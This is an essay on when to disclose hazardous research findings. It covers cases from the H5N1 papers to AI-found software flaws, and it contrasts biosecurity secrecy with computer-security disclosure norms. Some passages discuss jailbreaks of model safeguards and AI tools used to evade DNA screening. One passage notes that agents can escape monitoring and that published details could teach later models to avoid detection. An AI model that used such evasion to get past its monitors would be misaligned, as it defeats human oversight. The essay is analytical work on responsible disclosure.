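In 2004 an American expert panel recommended close scrutiny for seven types of research, including experiments to make a vaccine ineffective. It also called for a national advisory board. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in response and swore in its members in June 2005, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts. The board's best-known case came six years later.

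Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, each produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people in flu studies. Natural H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed about 59% of people with confirmed infections. The true rate is probably lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

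In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding on the authors or the journals, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from NIH, the American health research agency that had funded the work. NIH also announced that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

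The board's recommendation was unanimous. Berns and Casadevall (2012), writing with twenty fellow members, judged that the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and outweighed the benefits. They acknowledged that the basic finding was valuable, because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals. Governments could prepare for that possibility without knowing how to bring it about. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared biologists' situation to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

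A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 reached the opposite conclusion. More than twenty scientists, officials and others advised publishing both papers in full, and *Science* decided to wait for further discussion, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Paper Publication Delayed*. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, after the two teams had revised their papers and clarified some of the results. Its members questioned the teams in person, saw unpublished data about the virus in nature and attended a classified security briefing.

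This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side:

| Question | The twelve in favour of publishing Fouchier's paper | The six against |
|---|---|---|
| Would it help someone make a weapon soon? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes. They appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original virus |
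| Would it help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of viruses in nature and decisions about vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and watching for the laboratory's changes could distract from more important ones |
| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes. Other countries might stop cooperating if the United States kept back useful health information | Cooperation was essential, but its benefits were unlikely to be fully realised in the near term |

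The first disagreement was over whether the virus was as dangerous as it looked, and eighteen people with the same manuscripts and briefings could not settle it. Good judgment about sharing therefore depends heavily on technical judgment, and an employer could not test a candidate's discretion simply by asking whether they would have published Fouchier's paper. Surveys of life scientists can measure expert disagreement more broadly than a single vote.

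The reason so many members changed their minds is harder to explain. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought they had come to understand the work's value for public health. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions. NIH told CIDRAP that the agenda had been careful and designed for a rigorous scientific review, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. In April the NIH director and the American health secretary accepted the new advice, and both papers appeared within two months.

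The board's preferred compromise, sharing the details only with people who needed them, was also unavailable. The government had hoped in December to arrange this, but in March the board was still calling for a way to do it and pointing to unsolved legal questions. (A 2025 study of DNA-synthesis screening did have such an arrangement.) Without controlled access, health officials in countries with H5N1 could get the details only if everyone else could too. The board noted that institutions should identify these problems early in a project, before there is a manuscript.

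The argument continued after publication. Flu researchers had paused such experiments during the dispute, and the American government introduced new rules for reviewing them. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both signed the board's 2012 warning, observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. Casadevall still sees a purpose in some of these experiments. In Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), he imagines a virus that has just jumped to a new species. Scientists might want to learn whether it could spread further, but the experiment to find out could extend its range.

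### When researchers withheld a toxin's sequence

In 2013 another team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The team left out the genetic sequence, much as the board had first asked the flu researchers to leave out details of their work. The journal agreed because no treatment existed.

Lewis and colleagues describe the drawbacks of withholding the toxin's sequence. Few other groups could study the toxin, so few could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples of the organism, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first team had reported and contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Publishing the sequence might have exposed the mistake earlier.

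### Horsepox

In January 2018, Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta published a paper with a colleague in *PLOS ONE* on their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is apparently extinct in nature. They had worked with a company that hoped to use the virus in a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans had described the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017. The journal's committee on dual-use research reviewed the manuscript and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

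Critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Esvelt, whose warning about lone scientists came out of this dispute, objected that publishing the methods had led to media coverage that spelled out the implications. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz questioned the benefits, arguing that good smallpox vaccines already existed and there was little need for another.

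Noyce and Evans replied to their critics later that year in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, writing that their work showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology. This can support either side of the debate. A government that had relied on the destruction of smallpox stocks needed to know that synthesis might make a new supply possible, but that information might also be useful to someone looking for a supply.

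*The Case for More Pox Research*, in Nautilus, defends the field more broadly. People no longer receive smallpox vaccines, which also protected against monkeypox, so a more contagious form of monkeypox would reach large populations without immunity. Monkeypox, now called mpox, spread to more than a hundred countries in 2022. The outbreak supports the case for studying pox viruses, though not necessarily for synthesising horsepox or publishing how to do it.

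The case also divided people over the unilateralist's curse. One comment in Nonlinear's digest treats the curse as a reason for more openness, because someone will release the idea anyway. Florian Dorner, who annotated the digest, replied that openness also lets more people learn about dangerous things, raising the chance that one will act badly. His reply is more persuasive when the hazardous part of an idea is hard to find. By the time *PLOS ONE* made its decision, anyone who read the news knew the synthesis had worked, and only the details were left to protect.

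### Toxic molecules and mirror life

The 2022 case involved AI directly. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to search for new drugs and normally steered its model away from toxic molecules. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. As an exercise, the company's scientists steered the model towards toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical weapons, though the scientists did not synthesize any of them.

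Fabio Urbina and three co-authors described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Two of the four worked outside the company and knew weapons control. The paper does not include the list of candidates. The four wanted to alert other drug developers, who had given little thought to misuse, and admitted they had been naive about it themselves.

An obvious criticism of the article is that it publicised a use of such models that hostile readers might not have considered. However, someone would still have to make and deliver a predicted molecule to use it as a weapon, and governments already know of many poisons that are deadly enough. Drug companies probably learned the most from the article, since a state with a chemical weapons programme had less need of new candidates and an amateur could do little with them. The company's scientists had discovered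 the problem only because someone asked them to look for it, which shows that even careful researchers can need an outsider's question to recognise a hazard.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". Many biological molecules, such as proteins, come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop these bacteria. They thought that creating mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and urged researchers not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

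"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a short article by 38 scientists, was released with a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists had debated how much to publish, because a detailed report could draw the attention of someone who wanted to cause great harm. But researchers were already pursuing mirror cells for legitimate reasons, and a vague warning might not have persuaded them or their funders to stop. Other scientists also needed the reasoning to find mistakes in it. Some critics consider the danger speculative and worry that alarm will hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules, work that the 38 scientists did not oppose.

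### One team's decision and wide consultation

The next table compares who made each decision and what they kept back.

| Disclosure | Who decided | Outside review | Details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | The research team and its institute | A few experts and the Australian government | None known |
| H5N1, 2012 | The two teams and the journals, after government advice | The American board twice, and a World Health Organization meeting | The board first asked for the methods to stay out, then reversed |
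| Horsepox, 2018 | The research team and the journal | The journal's committee | None known |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Four authors | Two of the four came from outside the company | The list of candidates |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 authors from several fields | Wide discussion before publication | The authors debated the level of detail |

The horsepox and H5N1 papers are the most useful to compare because both described how to make a virus that critics considered dangerous to discuss. A small team and one journal settled the horsepox case, while the H5N1 review took months and involved dozens of people across several countries. Both papers came out with their methods. The H5N1 consultation improved the manuscripts and led to new rules for later research, but it also gave the work enormous publicity. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to release something reveals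 to hostile readers which approaches experts fear most.

The outcome for Fouchier's paper also depended on the voting rule. A simple majority was enough to approve it, but the six dissenters would have blocked it if any board member could have done so alone. The December decision was unanimous, so it would have been the same under any voting rule, but it rested on incomplete information and lasted less than four months.

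The mirror-life group consulted more people than the horsepox team and did so much earlier than the H5N1 reviewers. Nobody had built a mirror organism, so there was no finished method to suppress, and scientists could still change their plans. The group also included people who stood to lose from a halt, such as researchers who had worked on mirror cells, so its agreement is more convincing than a vote among security specialists would have been. But consulting so many people meant that all of them had to be discreet until the group decided what to make public.

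### What the absence of attacks can show

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these papers. That does not prove they were safe to publish, because even if they had created a small risk of catastrophe, there would usually have been no attack yet. By 2026, about 25 years had passed since publication for mousepox, 14 for the two H5N1 papers (counted as one), 8 for horsepox and 4 for the toxic molecules, a total of 51 years. The table shows how likely it is that no attack would have happened in that time if each paper carried the same yearly risk.

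| Yearly chance that a paper leads to an attack | Chance of no attack so far |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 95% |
| 1% | about 60% |
| 5% | about 7% |

The record is therefore decent evidence against a risk as high as 5% a year, but almost no evidence against a risk of 0.1%. If the attack killed a million people, even that smaller risk would mean an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Governments may also have kept failed plots secret. While the paper stays in print, the risk can grow as equipment becomes cheaper and more people gain the skills to use the method.

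None of this shows that publication was a mistake either. The critics have not identified a plot that relied on one of these papers, and the yearly risk could be far below 0.1%. The benefits are just as hard to trace. If a laboratory recognises a dangerous strain of flu early because it knows from the H5N1 papers which changes to look for, the outbreak may never happen, and nobody will be able to say how many lives were saved.

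## How biosecurity and computer security differ on disclosing vulnerabilities

Critics attacked the mousepox and H5N1 papers for describing a danger in detail. Computer security researchers routinely do this, and their colleagues admire them for it. AI companies need people from both fields, since biologists have to judge some test results and security engineers have to attack the models. People with opposite habits about disclosure may therefore have to handle the same finding.

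### Kaufman's comparison

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, described three habits that are good in computer security but would be harmful in biosecurity. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they found a flaw so that others can learn to find similar ones, though they may first give the vendor about 90 days to fix it. They try to break into new systems and publish tools that automate the search for flaws. They also persist in trying to work out things they have been told they don't need to know.

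Kaufman thought these habits had done computer security a lot of good. Someone who brings them to biosecurity meets people who keep quiet about dangers they have discovered and discourage others from looking for more. He wrote that the newcomer will find this strange and "potentially rotten".

To explain the caution, Kaufman compared biology to an imagined world in which nobody had ever released the famous computer worms, and the few people who noticed common flaws had kept them to themselves. In that world, computer security never became a field, yet society came to depend on driverless cars and robot surgeons that any serious attacker could take over. The only reason disaster hasn't struck is that the people with the skill to cause it have better things to do. If researchers suddenly began publishing flaws, attackers could use them long before anyone had learned to fix them.

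Some readers replied that such a world could not last, because somebody would soon exploit the flaws for profit or for fun. Kaufman agreed that it could never have come about. He meant only to show that a norm can work well in one setting and do great harm in another. He added that security researchers are attacking AI agents before people rely on them heavily, whereas nobody could test living things before depending on them.

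Kaufman was describing the norms of biosecurity specialists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and of like-minded people. An older culture within biology is even more open than computer security. It developed when the main threats were natural diseases, not people who might use published research to cause harm. He thinks that culture suits the present very poorly. An employer therefore can't tell from a biology degree whether a candidate is used to secrecy or to publishing openly.

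### What people can do once they know about a flaw

Kaufman attributes most of the differences to what happens after a discovery. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. One company wrote the browser, so the researcher knows whom to tell. Its engineers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Users who can't wait can switch off the affected feature, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

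Suppose a researcher finds a change that lets a virus evade a vaccine. No company is responsible for fixing the human immune system. A new vaccine may take years, a general defence against such changes may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be very expensive.

The harm from an attack differs too. Most attacks on computers cost money or expose private data, while a pandemic could kill millions of people who had no connection with the research. A software company may also lose customers over its own flaws, and publicity makes that more likely, but publicity puts no similar pressure on anyone when the flaw is in the human body.

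Attackers' motives also differ between the two fields. Thieves can steal a lot of money by exploiting computer flaws, so they would look for them even if honest researchers stayed silent. Hardly anyone could profit from a pandemic, so silence among biologists may protect the public for longer.

Many biosecurity specialists work closely with the universities that carry out risky research, which makes them more like a company's own security department than like independent hackers. Their silence might protect the public, but it might also protect their institutions from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Computer security is also still poor, and it is uncertain how much openness has helped it. If researchers had shared the most common flaws only with governments and other specialists, computer security might be no worse.

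### Schneier's case against secrecy in virology

In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012), Bruce Schneier drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own field, cryptography. He wrote the essay for *Science* after the dispute over the H5N1 papers, and considered only whether secrecy could work, not whether the papers were dangerous.

Cryptographers publish their encryption methods and keep only the key secret, because a user can easily replace a leaked key but can't replace a leaked method. A biological finding resembles the method. Schneier argued that leaving out the technical details helps little, because researchers can reproduce a result much more easily once they know it is possible. He also expected that what is impossible today would be a doctoral thesis in 20 years. Hackers might steal unpublished data from a networked computer. A national ban would move the research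 abroad, just as cryptography research shifted to Europe and Asia when the American government restricted its funding.

Schneier also described how software companies learned to take flaws seriously. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and companies often ignored the reports. When researchers announced flaws without giving details, companies called the flaws theoretical and threatened to sue. Researchers then published full details, sometimes including code that exploited the flaws, and companies began to issue patches quickly. Giving companies a month or two of warning before publication became common only after that. Schneier thinks companies would go back to ignoring reports if researchers could no longer threaten to publish.

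He wondered whether virologists could do something similar by working with vaccine developers, so that a vaccine was ready when the results were published. One reader of his blog objected that "people can't be patched". Another pointed out that a vaccine might take years or decades, and doubted that anyone could keep the secret that long. A third asked who would receive the private report, since no single organisation can produce the fix.

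The longer a repair takes, the more likely an attacker is to find the same flaw independently before the fix arrives. The table gives a rough estimate of that likelihood, assuming the chance of discovery is the same each day.

| Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Fix takes two weeks | Fix takes 90 days | Fix takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 9% | 84% |
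| 1% | 13% | 60% | almost 100% |

A software vulnerability can often stay secret until it is fixed, but a biological finding is much less likely to stay secret until a new vaccine is ready. So Schneier is right that governments shouldn't rely on keeping biological findings secret forever. But that doesn't mean researchers should publish them, because publication gives them to attackers immediately. If an attack could kill a million people, delaying attackers by several years is very valuable, especially if governments use the time to prepare defences that work against many diseases.

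### Coordinated disclosure and its effects

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher first tells the party who can fix a flaw, then publishes once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to issue a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Under this *90+30 policy*, a flaw that the vendor patches on day 47 becomes public on day 77.

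The deadline gives vendors an incentive to fix flaws quickly. It also reflects the chance that an attacker already knows about the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) considered this common enough to influence its policy. By then vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. That figure comes from Google and doesn't show how quickly vendors would have fixed the flaws without a deadline.

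*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect of disclosure using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The paper suggests that the centre's close contacts with vendors and its analysis of flaws might explain the difference, so a trusted go-between, like the threat of publicity, may speed up repairs.

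The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same team's data had survived, and found the curves hard to reconcile with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But these simple curves can mislead. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster, so if researchers tend to report severe flaws privately, private reporting will look more effective than it is.

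Faster patches are worth having only if publication doesn't cause too many attacks in the meantime. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, pointed out that the best policy depends critically on how the number of attacks changes with disclosure and with patching. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares researchers' full and limited disclosures of flaws. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws.

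*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure again brought attacks sooner and to slightly more targets, but the total number of attacks fell slightly, perhaps because defenders also reacted sooner. Together, these studies support giving vendors a limited head start before disclosure, but they don't show that 90 days is the right length. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a public body can choose the length, taking into account how it affects the speed and quality of the vendor's repair.

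Biology has almost no evidence like this and could hardly collect it. Security companies record enough attacks for researchers to compare disclosure policies. The contested biology papers have led to no known attacks, so researchers have no attack rates to compare. Biology also has no vendors, so researchers can't measure how quickly they respond.

### A biological flaw with a software patch

One recent biological finding did have vendors. Companies that synthesize DNA use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop began to ask whether AI could defeat this screening. AI protein-design tools can "paraphrase" a toxin by rewriting its sequence while preserving its structure and possibly its effect.

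In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available tools to design variants of hazardous proteins on a computer and test whether screening software would catch them. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants, and the software didn't reliably catch them. The researchers did not show that the variants would work as toxins.

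The researchers treated the problem as a "zero-day", a software flaw that has no patch yet. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop patches. They published their work in *Science* in October 2025, after screening companies had widely adopted the patches.

Before publishing, the team asked government agencies and biosecurity organisations how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team chose tiered access. Anyone can read the paper, but researchers who want the sensitive data or code must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, and state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement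 that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. In 2012, the American biosecurity board had wanted controlled access for the H5N1 papers but couldn't get it.

The method succeeded because the flaw was in software that a fairly small number of organisations could update. It would not have worked for the toxins themselves, which cannot be patched. The repaired software may still need replacing. In July 2026 much of the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening should instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

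Screening also creates a disclosure problem. If scientists identify a virus that could cause a pandemic, DNA companies need its sequence to block orders for it, but a public list of such sequences would help attackers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes software to address this problem. The software checks orders while keeping them private and can run with the small synthesis machines laboratories are starting to buy. Its developers expect advances in protein design to gradually make it less effective.

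### AI-found flaws and the 90-day deadline

AI was straining the methods of computer security while biologists were borrowing them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within about a month.

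Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. A serious flaw that the model found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. A small team that can repair only one such flaw at a time can repair about six in 90 days, so a seventh would become public before the team had fixed it.

Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows the backlog. By 2 November, Claude models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic and these companies had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. This rate can't fairly be compared with Project Zero's 97.7%, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic had sent more than half of them without independent checks, so some may be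 false alarms.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) keeps the 90-day default but commits the company to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws that AI agents find in other organisations' software.

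Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, by contrast moved toward public disclosure. Researchers running the same AI tools on the same code were sending duplicate reports to a private mailing list. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports…*. In May 2026 he proposed making AI-found security bugs public, in a message that Joshua Peisach (2026) quoted in reply. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day.

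| Policy | If there is no fix | Once there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Publish after 90 days | Wait another 30 days |
| Anthropic | Publish after 90 days, or 14 days later if a fix is close | Usually wait 45 days |
| Anthropic, for critical flaws that attackers are already using | Aim for a fix within 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish sooner than 45 days |
| Linux kernel, for flaws found with AI | Treat as public from the start | No further wait |

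Other maintainers share the kernel developers' doubts. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes a colleague who was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw a researcher finds with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He adds that the developers of several programs that direct internet traffic seem to agree.

The value of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days depends on how many people can use the tool that found it. If thousands can, an attacker may find the same flaw on the same day, and secrecy mostly prevents honest people from helping with the repair. If only a few organisations can, as with Mythos Preview in its first months, secrecy gives defenders time to fix the flaw. That time may be short, since Anthropic expected many companies to develop similar models soon. Publishing everything at once is also risky. The 2015 attack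 study found full disclosure most harmful when researchers were reporting many flaws.

A company that finds thousands of flaws also has to show that it keeps its own deadlines. About three weeks after the dashboard appeared, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed after 90 days. VulnCheck also criticised the policy's wording. In one sentence, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or a patch, whichever comes first, but in another it calls for waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. These are compatible if Anthropic means to publish less at first, but the policy doesn't explain this.

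Anthropic and Google now disclose that a flaw exists before they disclose its details. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details, so that outsiders can later check that the details haven't changed. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). It hoped this would help companies that build on other companies' software get fixes to their users faster. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial. In biology, an early announcement could do much more harm because, as Schneier wrote in 2012, "the very existence of a result can provide much of the road map".

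Glasswing began with confidentiality agreements, which partners had requested. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that Anthropic later relaxed them so that partners could share important findings more widely. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most of them.

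### How each profession could misjudge AI safety findings

AI safety staff handle some findings that resemble software flaws and others that resemble dangerous biology. The table shows mistakes a person could make by applying one field's habits to every finding. The last two columns are predictions based on each field's norms, not results from a study of staff.

| Finding | Who can fix it | Likely mistake from computer security habits | Likely mistake from biosecurity habits |
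|---|---|---|---|
| A way past a model's safeguards | The developer, often quickly | Publishing the dangerous answers as proof | Telling too few people for the flaw to get fixed |
| A capability insight | Nobody | Publishing after 90 days | Guarding an idea that rivals already use |
| A biology test result | The developer can strengthen the model, but nobody can withdraw a description of a threat | Releasing the questions and answers so that others can repeat the test | Withholding a reassuring result that outsiders need to check |
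| A weakness in the monitoring of AI agents | The company, though it may need years of research | Keeping to a deadline when no fix is possible yet | Staying silent while the company delays |

A safeguard bypass is the closest to an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting* offers a private form for reporting "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently get a model to answer forbidden questions about biological threats. A security engineer would know to use such a form, but might also want to prove the flaw with a demonstration, as is normal in the field. The demonstration could contain a dangerous answer, which would remain dangerous after the developer fixed the bypass. A biosecurity specialist would probably leave the answer out, but might hesitate to write down the method even for the developer, who needs it to repair the model.

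The engineer might also object to Anthropic's disclosure terms. Its policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell third parties about a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. Anthropic applies a default disclosure deadline of 90 days to flaws in other organisations' software, so a researcher could fairly ask for a similar limit. If Schneier is right about why companies patch, a company that controls when a flaw is disclosed has less reason to fix it quickly. The restriction could also stop a researcher from warning a rival company whose model has the same weakness.

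Unlike a software flaw, an insight into AI capabilities has no vendor who can repair it before publication. If a researcher discovers why a training method works so well and waits 90 days to publish, the only effect is that rivals get the idea three months later. The caution of biosecurity fits this case better. But a researcher who applies that caution to every training trick will hide ideas that other laboratories already use, and colleagues who need them for safety research will have to rediscover them.

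Handling the results of a biology test on an AI model requires both fields' approaches. If the test shows that the model gives useful help with one stage of making a pathogen, an attacker could learn from the full test which stage amateurs find difficult and what kind of help they need. That information could remain useful for years, even after the developer trains the model to refuse. A security engineer might consider the problem fixed after that training and publish the full test. A biosecurity specialist would see the danger, but might be just as secretive about a reassuring result.

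How to handle a monitoring weakness depends on its cause. If an agent escapes notice because of a badly written rule in the monitoring program, the company can correct the rule in days, and a deadline is reasonable. If it escapes notice because nobody can read enough of its reasoning, a fix may take years of research. Publishing the details also carries an unusual risk, because companies train models on internet text, and a later model could learn from them how to avoid being caught. Saying nothing is no better, because the company may then feel no pressure to act. The evaluator can instead tell the company privately and, if it does nothing, go to its board or to a regulator that can keep the details confidential.

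Curiosity could cause trouble with any of these findings. Ignoring "you don't need to know that" is a good rule in security engineering, but an embedded evaluator who follows it may open systems the company never agreed to show. The company then has reason to end the visit, even if the evaluator finds a real flaw. Someone from the more cautious side of biosecurity would be less likely to break the agreement, but also less likely to notice a problem nobody had asked them to look for.

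## Written norms on sharing in the AI safety and biosecurity communities

Security engineers and biosecurity specialists may handle sensitive findings differently, so an organisation that hires both has reason to write down rules for them. Several groups in AI safety and biosecurity have published such rules, which differ in who decides what to share, how much colleagues may tell one another, and what happens after a mistake.

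### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers the company's employees, interns and collaborators. It applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Covered information includes code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a technique somebody else has published, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

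Every project gets one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the company's "infohazard coordinator" |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture's own staff | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already fully open, and the company assumes it can't take the information back |

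The coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive, knows about every secret and private project and answers questions about doubtful cases. An employee can ask to start a project as a secret without giving a special reason, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. To bring a colleague into a secret project, a member talks to the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection. Members may tell non-members only that they work on something secret, and they should share the project's contents by word of mouth where possible.

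In a forum post that accompanied the policy, Conjecture explained why it does not trust all its staff with every secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. The policy is meant to prevent accidental leaks, and the company planned to deal with spies separately.

The post also covers situations that staff might meet. Suppose someone at a social event mentions a clever idea related to an employee's secret project, and the two may never meet again. The employee may listen and find out how far the other person has got, but may not discuss the project, because the company deliberately makes adding someone to a secret a slow process. An employee who lets something slip should tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it, because a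 clumsy request for silence could draw attention to what was said.

At Conjecture, intentional leaks lead to immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders, but staff are encouraged to report accidental ones quickly so that the company can improve its rules. This makes it safer to admit a mistake. The coordinator decides whether a leak was accidental and must let everyone who knew the secret see how he reached the verdict. If he is the suspect, the next executive in line takes over, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never received a written explanation, so a similar rule there would have given them, or at least their closest colleagues, more information about the decision.

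The policy of keeping secrets out of writing leaves less for a thief to copy, but it leaves no record if two people later disagree about what one of them had permission to say. The policy's requirement that everyone agree is also very strict. In the earlier model of independent errors, five people who must all agree would publish a finding worth +1 only about 42% of the time. A team that discusses the decision would probably do better, though it would then have to convince the outsiders.

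Conjecture acknowledged that keeping secrets was a strain for its staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues and often talked about work. The company thought it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets, but admitted that it could not be perfectly selective and that most people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. It therefore considered ways to reduce the strain, such as making sure nobody worked only on secret projects, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project. It also told staff not to treat access to secrets as a sign of status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one does not.

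### MIRI's default of non-disclosure

Conjecture assigns a level to each project. MIRI, a much older AI safety institute, had already adopted a stricter policy. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research, in a field where people routinely post papers online before review.

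MIRI hoped to replace confused ideas about intelligence with clear ones, but Soares could not tell in advance which clear ideas would also help someone build more powerful AI. He thought a safety result would be harmless to publish if it resembled interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. It might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. In that case, the danger might become apparent only years after publication.

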